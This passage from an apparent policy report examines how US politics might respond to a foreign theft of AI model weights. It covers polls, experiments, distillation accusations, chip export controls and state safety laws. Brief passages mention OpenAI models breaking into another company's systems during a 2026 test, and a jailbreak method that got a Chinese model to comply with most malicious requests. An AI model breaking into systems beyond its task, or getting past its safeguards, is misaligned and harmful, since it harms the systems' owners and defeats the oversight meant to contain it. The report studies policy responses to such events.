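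The best reply to Abiri is that companies also used national security to ask for more government involvement. In the same round of submissions, Anthropic wanted federal agencies to be able to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system," and OpenAI wanted them to share classified intelligence about threats. Government testing is one of the main things safety advocates want. A company can also prefer one federal rule to fifty state rules without opposing all rules. If China would use a lead in AI to threaten other countries, it is reasonable to count lost time as a drawback of regulation.

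This reply is right that security language is not used only to oppose oversight. It also counts against the prediction that people who describe a danger to the nation will ask for controls and secrecy while others ask for testing, because here the same companies described the danger and asked for the testing. The reply is less convincing on state laws, because OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal arrangement in place of duties that states could enforce. Abiri quotes selected passages without counting them, so the article can't show whether the companies asked for less government more often than for more.

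### Whether the argument has worked

The argument that the US must compete with China is popular, but it does not always determine policy. Supporters used it to defend a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House passed in May 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July, and California, New York and Illinois then went ahead with their safety laws.

The argument did better with the president, who could revoke Biden's order without a vote. In December 2025 he signed another order against state AI laws, and his administration again cited competition with China. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that governors and lawmakers from both parties objected. Congress made little progress on the issue that month, though it did pass a defense act with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. These results fit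 the view that the same argument's success depends on who has to approve the measure.

None of these studies compares similar texts from before and after January 2025, or before and after the distillation accusations of 2026. Leach's hearings end in 2024, the Georgetown count stops in March 2025, and Guo and Zhang report results for all three years together. Only scattered comparisons are available, such as Altman's Senate testimony. Two years after he proposed a licensing agency, he told another Senate hearing that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." By then the president had changed, the competition had grown and OpenAI had more to lose, so it is impossible to tell from his words which of these mattered. To measure the effect of a theft, researchers will need to follow the same speakers in the same kinds of settings, starting before the news breaks.

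A theft would also change which arguments sound convincing. Some critics in He and Heeks's review say the China threat is exaggerated because Chinese AI is far behind. Abiri says that giving up safety for speed is pointless because China catches up within months, and cites a fall in the performance gap from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The first argument would be hard to make once China was found to have a copy of the best American model. The second would become stronger, since a spy could erase even a large lead by copying the leading model.

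## Surveys and experiments on public reactions

No published experiment appears to have tested how learning that a foreign state stole an AI model's weights affects which domestic AI rules people want. The nearest evidence comes from polls about AI and China, and from experiments in which people saw news of cyberattacks or read warnings about Chinese spying. This evidence suggests that a theft would modestly increase support for security measures, but it is much less informative about whether support for safety rules would fall.

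### What Americans wanted before any theft

In late September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 people. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54 percent of Republicans also said "too fast."

In the same poll, about eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important for the government, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The parties agreed about human control but not about competition. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was important for the United States to be the leader in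 AI.

Support for the contest with China appears higher in another poll. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated US leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 percent rated it at 10. The 72 percent includes lukewarm answers of 6, whereas AP-NORC counted only the two strongest answers.

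None of these questions required a trade-off. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the American lead. Most wanted stricter rules, even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than other voters. In March 2025, the firm had found majorities for stricter rules at home, for keeping the American lead and for slowing China's AI development. Many voters want both safety and security, so concern about security seems to add to concern about safety more than it displaces it.

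Some similar polls are less useful than their headlines suggest. TIME reported in 2024 that 75 percent of voters in each party preferred a careful approach to AI over racing to be first. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who cared only about national security could choose it too. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, March 2026) reports on a poll that the Human Artistry Campaign commissioned. The campaign represents actors, musicians and writers, who have their own reasons to want limits on AI.

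Better evidence comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries including the United States. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge policies with randomly varied features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. On average, people preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. They also preferred international rules to national ones, though news of Chinese spying might weaken that preference. These averages combine all seven countries, so Americans' preferences may differ.

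The forced-choice questions also present losing the lead as a result of regulation. After a theft, China would have the model even though no American rule had slowed anyone down. Some voters might decide that regulation had never been the main danger to the lead, and others that the country could no longer risk regulating AI.

### News of cyberattacks

Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021), in *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of cyberattacks on national infrastructure. The attacks killed people in only some of the reports. The reports increased support for strict cybersecurity rules, apparently by making people feel more threatened.

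Israeli participants who saw a deadly attack tended to support requiring the government to alert citizens to cyberattacks, while those who saw a nonlethal one leaned more toward oversight policies. A theft of weights would probably kill nobody at first, so if Americans reacted the same way, the news might increase support for oversight. Safety advocates could then try to extend that oversight from a company's security to its models.

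A later experiment gives reason for caution. In *Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance*, Snider, Cohen and colleagues (2025) put 163 Jewish Israelis in a virtual railway station. One group saw a train derail and explode, then heard on the news that hackers had caused the crash and killed seven people. Another group saw the same crash but heard that a bomb had caused it, and a control group watched the train arrive safely. Everyone then answered two questions on a 1-to-6 scale about security cameras and state monitoring of private conversations on social networks.

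Support for surveillance was 0.02 points lower in the group exposed to the supposed cyberattack than in the control group, which is effectively no difference. Support was 0.39 points higher for each extra point of perceived threat to the nation, but this doesn't show that fear caused the support, since people who already favor strong security measures may also see more threats. With only 59 people in the cyberattack group and 45 in the control group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a modest one.

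Both experiments used attacks on infrastructure, which are more frightening than a theft of model weights. Kostyuk and Wayne (2021), in *The Microfoundations of State Cybersecurity*, studied data breaches. A breach that affected people personally made them see more risk and say they would be more careful online, though their behavior was harder to change. A theft of weights would affect few people personally, so even this reaction might be weaker.

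News of an attack can also reduce trust in government. *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes a sharp and lasting fall in trust after a real attack. It also describes an experiment in which frightening attacks by terrorist groups made people more willing to give up civil liberties. After a theft, a president might therefore face voters who accept stronger measures in principle but doubt that the officials who failed to stop the theft should run them.

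### Warnings about Chinese spying

The most relevant American experiment is Yeung and Xu's *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*. In September 2023, they gave some respondents a short intelligence warning that China was building a world-class military, subsidizing its companies, and "using intelligence services to steal information." Others received no warning. They told recipients that the warning came from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. Respondents wrote a few sentences about the warning, then rated four policies on a five-point scale.

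The table gives the change in support compared with people who read no warning. Each range covers the three versions of the warning.

| Policy | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Financial support for companies in strategic industries | +0.14 to +0.27 | +0.21 to +0.37 |
| Limits on scientific exchange with China | +0.02 to +0.10 | +0.19 to +0.32 |
| Much less trade with China, even at a cost to consumers | +0.03 to +0.20 | +0.13 to +0.29 |
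| More military spending | +0.12 to +0.21 | +0.08 to +0.19 |

All the estimates are positive but small, and several, including all three for Republicans on scientific exchange, are too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Still, the warning increased support for industrial policy in both parties. It also made Democrats more willing to restrict the flow of knowledge to China, which is the purpose of many export controls. Republicans already supported such limits more strongly, so their support had less room to grow.

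The warning did not make people significantly more likely to call China a threat, which fits poorly with the idea that people support exceptional measures because a speech has persuaded them of a danger. More likely, most Americans already believed in the danger by 2023, and the warning reminded them of it just before they answered questions about policy. News of a theft of weights would reach a similar audience, so it might change what people want done more than what they think of China.

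Yeung and Xu did not ask about safety rules, so their results can't show whether support for national security measures replaces support for safety rules or exists alongside it. They also combined spying with military and trade threats, so their results don't show how much the spying contributed.

*Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) reports an experiment on support for harsher measures. In October 2023, 3,281 American adults read a warning that China was expanding its military and economic influence, spying on Americans and able to disrupt power grids. The warning came from a think tank labeled Democratic, Republican or nonpartisan. Respondents then answered on seven-point scales, where higher numbers meant more support for restrictions.

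Among those who read the nonpartisan version, support averaged 4.73 for more government inspection of social media content and 4.32 for a politician who wanted to ban certain platforms. Support for the idea that a president may ignore the Supreme Court on national security averaged only 3.32, below the midpoint. These readers seem to have accepted new controls more readily than the breaking of basic rules, and accepting such rule-breaking is the Copenhagen School's test of securitization. But the experiment had no comparison group that read no warning, so the averages may simply reflect what Americans already thought.

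The party of the messenger made little overall difference in either experiment. That would help a Republican president announcing a theft, since AP-NORC found that only 31 percent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. But the messenger's party sometimes changed the gap between Republicans and Democrats. In bin Oslan's experiment, Republicans were 0.64 points more willing than Democrats to support platform bans after a nonpartisan warning, but only about 0.2 points more willing when the warning came from a Democratic-leaning think tank. The Democratic label also opened a gap of about half a point over inspecting social media content, which Democrats favored more. A Republican label widened the gap over ignoring the Supreme Court from about 0.3 to 0.7 points, with Republicans more opposed, perhaps because Biden was president at the time. Yeung and Xu found that Biden's warning brought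 the parties closer on scientific exchange, because it moved Democrats more than Republicans. A warning about China is less divisive than a plan to override California's safety law, and neither experiment tested how voters react when a president combines the two.

### Arguments about a race

One of the earliest experiments to present AI as a race appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report. All respondents read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read an article urging heavy investment to stay ahead, while others read about the risk of a catastrophic war. Respondents rated two statements. One called for more investment in military AI so that the United States would not fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other called for cooperation with China, possibly on common safety standards, even if the United States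 gave up some of its advantages.

The article about staying ahead changed opinions very little. An article on the danger of war, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced agreement with the military investment by 27 percent, possibly because everyone, including the comparison group, had already read about the race and only the danger was new. Opinions on the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so people who wanted a stronger military were not noticeably less willing to cooperate on safety.

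America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found a larger shift in opinion. After people considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 percent wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, which the group describes as "a 14% increase" on their earlier answers. If that means 14 percentage points, the share rose from 19 percent, a large change for one argument. But the same people answered the same question twice, heard only one side of the case in between, and could probably guess which answer the pollster wanted. Even then, about two thirds did not choose the fastest option.

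After a real theft, voters would hear from the company, its critics, the president and Congress within days. The Change Research poll is somewhat closer to that situation because it put both considerations in one question, and most voters still chose rules. One-sided experiments therefore probably exaggerate how far news of a theft would move people away from regulation.

### Legislators and competitors

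The public's opinion may matter less than that of the people who must approve a measure. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails emphasized technological competition and others emphasized ethics. The researchers counted how many offices clicked on links, signed up for a webinar or attended it.

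Compared with emails that only described the think tank, emails that told a story increased this engagement by 34 percent, and emails with expert information increased it by 28 percent. The Living Library gives two examples of the stories: growing competition between the United States and China, and the arrest of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly identified with facial recognition. Legislators' offices were as interested in ethics as in competition. A click does not show how a legislator would vote, and few legislators had to decide anything about advanced AI in 2021. Still, the result does not support the idea that talk of a foreign rival naturally attracts more political attention than talk of harm at home.

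AI has also become more partisan since then. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states to study how an issue that had looked bipartisan became partisan. The more divided the parties are on AI, the less one can assume that their legislators would respond to a theft in the same way.

Companies face competitive pressure that poll respondents do not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a game in which they repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Players' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices, which also depended on early habits,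 the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind. A theft could create that fear by suddenly shrinking an American company's lead. The company might then cut corners on safety while the public still wanted strict rules. But the players were not running AI companies, so the experiment can't show how strong the effect would be in one.

### An experiment on stolen weights

Researchers could test the public's reaction to a theft directly. They would randomly assign Americans to read one of four news stories:

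- A company releases an ordinary new AI product.
- Criminals copy the weights of its best model.
- Chinese intelligence copies the same weights.
- Chinese intelligence copies them after the company ignored warnings from its own security staff.

Comparing reactions to the story about criminals with reactions to the one about Chinese spies would show how much a foreign state's involvement affects opinion. The final story would test whether reading about a careless company makes people want more regulation, as the satellite scandal of 1998 suggests. Half of each group would also read two short replies, one from an official asking Congress to override state AI laws and one from a critic asking for outside inspectors. Most earlier experiments lacked such opposing arguments.

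All respondents would then separately rate their support for required testing, published safety plans, independent audits, export controls on models, state secrecy, public funding for secure data centers and overriding state laws. Separate ratings matter because a forced choice between safety and security would prevent respondents from supporting both. If support for audits fell while support for secrecy rose, there would be some public backing for displacement, in which security measures replace safety measures. Increased support for both would mean the public favored addition, in which security measures are added to safety measures.

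An experiment would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.14-point increase in support for subsidies, the smallest increase Yeung and Xu found. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu piloted a related design in which people read about AI or electric vehicles from different countries and say whether the government should encourage or restrict their use. Advanced technology scored 3.5 when it was American and 2.6 when it came from a competitor. The pilot had only 199 people, far too few for precise estimates, and the researchers plan to recruit 2,200 in each country.

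Measuring how long the reaction lasts would be harder. Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the news, while Congress might take months to vote. Researchers could interview the same people again a month later, but they would have to leave thousands of people believing in a theft that never happened. They could say at the start that the story was invented, but people would probably react less strongly.

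Researchers could also ask a large panel the seven policy questions now and again if a real theft becomes public. This would show how people respond to actual news and opposing arguments, and whether their reactions fade. There would be no comparison group, so a change caused by layoffs or a stock market crash in the same month could be mistaken for an effect of the theft.

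## What Washington did after the distillation disclosures

Since January 2025, American companies and officials have repeatedly accused Chinese firms of copying American AI. They mostly allege distillation, which leaves the weights on the owner's servers, so these episodes only partly show how Washington would respond to a theft of weights. But the accusations reached many of the agencies and committees that would handle a theft, and the record of responses now covers nearly two years.

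### DeepSeek and the Google engineer

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a reasoning model called R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek said the final training run for the model R1 was built on had cost less than $6 million. A week later Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, then said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but didn't publish any.

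Governments first responded as they had to Huawei, by banning the product from their own systems. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on January 31, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Members of both parties in Congress proposed a similar ban for federal devices, and that December's defense authorization act required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. These bans protect information that officials might type into a Chinese app, but they don't stop anyone from copying an American model.

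Export controls on chips tightened and then loosened, and a year after the DeepSeek shock they were looser than before it. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a license for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits on sales to China. In May the department dropped a Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of some model weights. It relented on the H20 in July, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200.

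The case against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer mentioned to senators in 2026, had stronger evidence but less effect. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with copying files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in data centers, while secretly working with Chinese companies. In February 2025 they added charges of economic espionage, which require proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. The case seems to have led to no new AI rule, perhaps because existing law had worked. If officials treated stolen weights as an ordinary trade-secrets case, the political response might be just as limited.

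### From the February disclosures to the summer

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publicly alleged that their models had been distilled. OpenAI made its accusation against DeepSeek to the House's China committee. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, and attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax. Google described one campaign of over 100,000 prompts but did not explicitly name who was behind it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

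Congress and the White House responded in April. On April 15, two House Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later.

The committee's version would require federal agencies to identify foreign organizations that illicitly extract a model's technical characteristics to build or improve another model. The Commerce Department would share information about these threats with the owners of American models, and the offenders would face export controls and sanctions. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, including the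 cost of the equivalent of five full-time employees, and that the penalties would affect very few additional people or companies.

The bill then seems to have stalled. The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), lists House passage as pending. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass it. The TikTok bill, which also left committee with no votes against it, passed the House six days after that vote. If H.R. 8283 does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

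The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4, or NSTM-4, on April 23, the day after the committee vote. In it, the office accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to CNAS, the memorandum previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the offenders accountable.

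Witnesses at the hearings that followed in June and July testified about Chinese spying, but it is hard to trace any particular measure to the hearings. The next accusation drew more attention. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a capable model with downloadable weights, and a senior White House official said Moonshot had secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable to build it. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reports the charge but adds that ownership of the data in AI systems is itself contentious. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that K3 had packed a year of unsettled policy arguments into one news cycle.

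### The advisory and the House report

In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from American systems since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness." The agencies warned American organizations and recommended defenses, but they cannot impose penalties through an advisory.

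The Commerce Department could have gone much further by putting the accused companies on the Entity List, as it did with Huawei in 2019. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, it had not done so over distillation by mid-October, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on the practice. This counts against the prediction that measures the executive can take alone will go furthest, although the executive did act early by issuing a memorandum and a warning.

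The administration may have held back to avoid a fight with Beijing. In September, China threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The Trump administration had reportedly shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon for the sake of a trade truce, and restraint over distillation would be consistent with that decision. It is also unclear how much adding a company to the Entity List would achieve. Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, was already on the list when it released a model that the House Homeland Security Committee said could build complete tools for exploiting software flaws about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

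In October lawmakers from both parties proposed a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on resisting distillation. The bill would also bring companies together to work on cyber defense (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor said that it was "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead and that distillation rewarded stealing over innovation.

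The House Select Committee on China's November 20 report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), went beyond distillation. The committee had spent seven months investigating why American businesses use Chinese models, and had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. It found that businesses chose the models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. It also evaluated whether American strategy on open models leaves companies to choose between expensive American products and cheap Chinese ones.

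The report's Huawei comparison is persuasive about adoption, since companies now choose Chinese models for much the same reasons that rural carriers chose Huawei. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that models would be harder to remove than radios, because users can download, alter and rename them until nobody knows where they came from. But a company can switch models without replacing equipment on cell towers, so removal might cost less than it did for the carriers.

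The report groups its recommendations under five headings. "Build the American Alternative" is industrial policy. "Know What Is Running" would help businesses and the government see which models they depend on. The other three cover sharing threat information and strengthening defenses, punishing illicit extraction, and writing durable rules with allies. Two Republican chairmen who will lose their committees in January produced the report, but the 43–0 vote in April suggests that Democrats may keep some of the ideas.

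The table sorts the main responses by type.

| Response | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on DeepSeek on government systems, 2025 | Purchasing rule | Adopted by several states and, for the Pentagon, by Congress |
| License requirement for the H20 chip, April 2025 | Export control | Adopted, then relaxed within months |
| NSTM-4, April 2026 | Information sharing, with a promise of penalties | Issued |
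| H.R. 8283, April 2026 | Information sharing, export controls and sanctions | Proposed; approved in committee |
| Joint advisory, September 2026 | Information sharing | Published; not binding |
| NIST guidance bill, October 2026 | Information sharing | Proposed |
| House report, November 2026 | Industrial policy, information sharing and penalties | Recommendations only |

The Pentagon's DeepSeek ban is the only federal measure on the list that is both binding and still in force. The most common response is information sharing, which costs little and which almost nobody opposes. None of the measures classifies a model or the research behind it, and none requires American developers to test their models for safety or publish the risks.

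Companies imposed some secrecy themselves. Many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning because competitors can train on it, and Anthropic added further safeguards against distillation in October. This reasoning can also help outside researchers see why a model misbehaved, so concern about distillation may reduce the information available for safety work even without a change in the law. The 2026 disclosures can't fully explain the practice, though, because OpenAI was already hiding its models' reasoning in 2024, partly to protect its competitive position.

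### A spying scandal at Nvidia

The year's most politically damaging spying story, which was unrelated to distillation, began on October 29, when newspapers started reporting that US officials suspected a technology executive close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of working for Chinese intelligence. By November 6, according to *Congress will investigate* (Berkowitz, 2026), two newspapers had reported that Chinese spies had recruited her to persuade Huang to lobby for chip exports to China. Nvidia said the relationship was only a normal business contact and that nobody had shared sensitive information with her. Beijing denied using her to spy on Huang.

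Congress responded quickly to this espionage shock, although the facts were disputed and no model had been stolen. Within a week of the first report, Republican committee chairs demanded a briefing. Jensen Huang announced on November 12 that he was leaving his position, and Nvidia later created a board committee on national security and export compliance, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). House members questioned him behind closed doors on December 1. The chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness" to security risks, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026).

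On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported new limits on chip sales to China for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to put three bills into the annual defense package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, drawing partly on Bloomberg, describes their terms:

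- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
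- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, after giving allies 150 days to adopt similar rules.

These proposals predate the scandal. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers were already trying to add three export control measures to the defense bill. This supports Kingdon's view that a crisis gives old proposals a better chance. *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* (Tatlow, 2026) argues that the affair was really about weak export controls, and Congress seems to have reached the same conclusion.

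The scandal may have helped mainly by weakening the opposition. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully to remove a similar measure from the defense bill. A year later Jensen Huang had to answer senators' questions about smuggling on national television, and one senator accused him of now supporting what Nvidia had fought. Similarly, Loral's dealings with China made it a poor advocate against satellite controls in 1998. But Nvidia had also told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it had less to lose by giving in.

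These bills would take decisions away from the president, who had loosened the controls. In late 2026 the executive was more cautious than Congress, contrary to the predictions based on Huawei, which assumed that the executive would want to act and that Congress would be slower. After a theft, a president who wanted to preserve a trade deal might have to choose between signing a defense bill full of controls and vetoing it.

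### Safety rules over the same months

States continued to regulate AI safety. California enacted SB 53 eight months after the DeepSeek shock, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois passed the strictest of the three laws after the February disclosures, and its governor signed it in July 2026, about ten weeks after the White House memorandum. The Illinois law suggests that alarm about Chinese copying was not pushing safety rules aside.

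New York weakened one provision during this period, the clause on reporting stolen weights. Its legislators were dropping a security duty while federal officials were warning about AI theft, so the states and Washington seem to have been working on separate problems.

The timing of the federal government's moves against safety rules doesn't match the disclosures well either. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the market panic. He signed his order against state AI laws two months before the companies published their accusations. The House did pass a ban on state AI regulation after the panic, in May 2025, but the Senate didn't approve it.

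H.R. 8283 would probably leave California's, New York's and Illinois's laws in force. The Congressional Budget Office normally counts a federal override of state law as an "intergovernmental mandate", and it found none in the committee's version of the bill. The White House framework completed in August is voluntary and can't relieve developers of their duties under state law. It also doesn't restrict open models after release, so it does little about the Chinese models that had caused much of that summer's alarm.

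The change at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was less obvious. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model had complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This was real safety testing and gave users important information, but it also served as an argument for buying American. A government could keep doing such tests while giving less attention to the dangers of its own companies' products.

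Hansen makes a similar argument in a student magazine. The article begins with OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, and asks how to keep AI under human control. Although safety advocates could use the incident to demand inspections, the article first proposes controls on China, through H.R. 8283 and Entity List sanctions on Chinese labs, to give the United States time to develop AI safely. Extra time might help, but neither measure would require OpenAI to test its models differently.

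Congress was still considering harms at home. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed bills on deceptive advertising and AI impersonation of people, including one sponsored by two Republicans. These bills are much narrower than a general safety law for frontier models. On the whole, the record supports addition in the states, while in Congress the security measures made more progress than any broad safety law. It does not show that the security measures prevented such a law.

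### How much did distillation matter?

Officials have claimed more about distillation than the public evidence can support. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement." The House report says much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. The agencies may have secret evidence, but outsiders can't measure distillation's effect, according to CNAS, which considers distillation a serious threat. They would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that the Chinese developers will not share.

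Test scores don't establish whether Chinese developers copied American models. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on abstract puzzles. Their developers may have copied the skills that are easiest to extract, or they may have spent limited resources on the skills customers will pay for.

The volume of copied text is also less informative than it sounds. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. It says even a third of this would exceed, by orders of magnitude, the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek reportedly used to train R1, but a third is actually about 8 to 21 times as much. The three companies also did not take equal shares, and Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges, roughly 1 percent, to DeepSeek. At average length, these would contain 1.4 billion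 to 3.6 billion tokens, fewer than R1's own set of examples. The figures suggest that MiniMax used Claude heavily, but they provide much less information about DeepSeek, the company that first frightened Washington.

Competitive companies kept paying for distillation, which CNAS says would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they got nothing in return. This is the best argument that distillation works, and it is a good one, but it doesn't show that the companies would be far behind without it.

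DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, the company said it had not deliberately trained V3, the model underlying R1, on OpenAI's outputs, though web pages in its data contained some text that OpenAI's models had written. The September 2026 advisory contradicts this, saying that DeepSeek ran organized campaigns to train both models. The public can't check either account. DeepSeek has an obvious reason to deny the charge, and the agencies have not published the records that might prove it.

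The American companies also stand to gain from the accusation. In July Anthropic urged tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were catching up quickly through unauthorized distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Such controls would hamper companies that offer cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's products. The accusation may still be true, since Anthropic can see its own traffic far better than anyone else can. But Congress was relying heavily on evidence from companies that wanted its help, and would probably have to do so again after a theft of weights.

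Several other events pushed policy in the same direction. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April made AI-assisted hacking a more urgent concern, and that concern shaped the June executive order more than distillation did. The Commerce Department used export controls on AI models once that month, against an American developer. The midterm campaign made AI a bigger political issue, and the Nvidia scandal revived anger about chip sales.

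China's success may have been the most important cause of Washington's response. Investors panicked over R1 because it was good and cheap, before anyone had offered evidence of copying. If Moonshot had built K3 entirely by itself, many of the same lawmakers would probably still have wanted to restrict China's access to chips. A theft of weights might therefore cause much more alarm if a Chinese company released a product that Americans could recognize as a copy than if the thief used the model only for secret hacking.

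## The legal powers available and their first use on an AI model

If the public learned that a foreign state had stolen a model's weights, the president could restrict AI models within hours under a 2018 law. The Commerce Department did this to an American company in June 2026, though nobody had announced a theft. The president has much less power to make a company's own research secret, and would need Congress for most new spending.

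### How export law covers AI

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the president to regulate technology exports, mainly through the Commerce Department, as GAO, Congress's audit agency, explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

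If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose, but many AI researchers are in the country on temporary visas, so a control on weights would affect who could work on a model.

BIS usually makes rules in public, but it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement privately and immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, and that they are often a first step toward a public rule.

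The Biden administration wrote the first export control on model weights in January 2025, days before it left office, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly dealt with chips. The rule covered only the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally have refused a license to export them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

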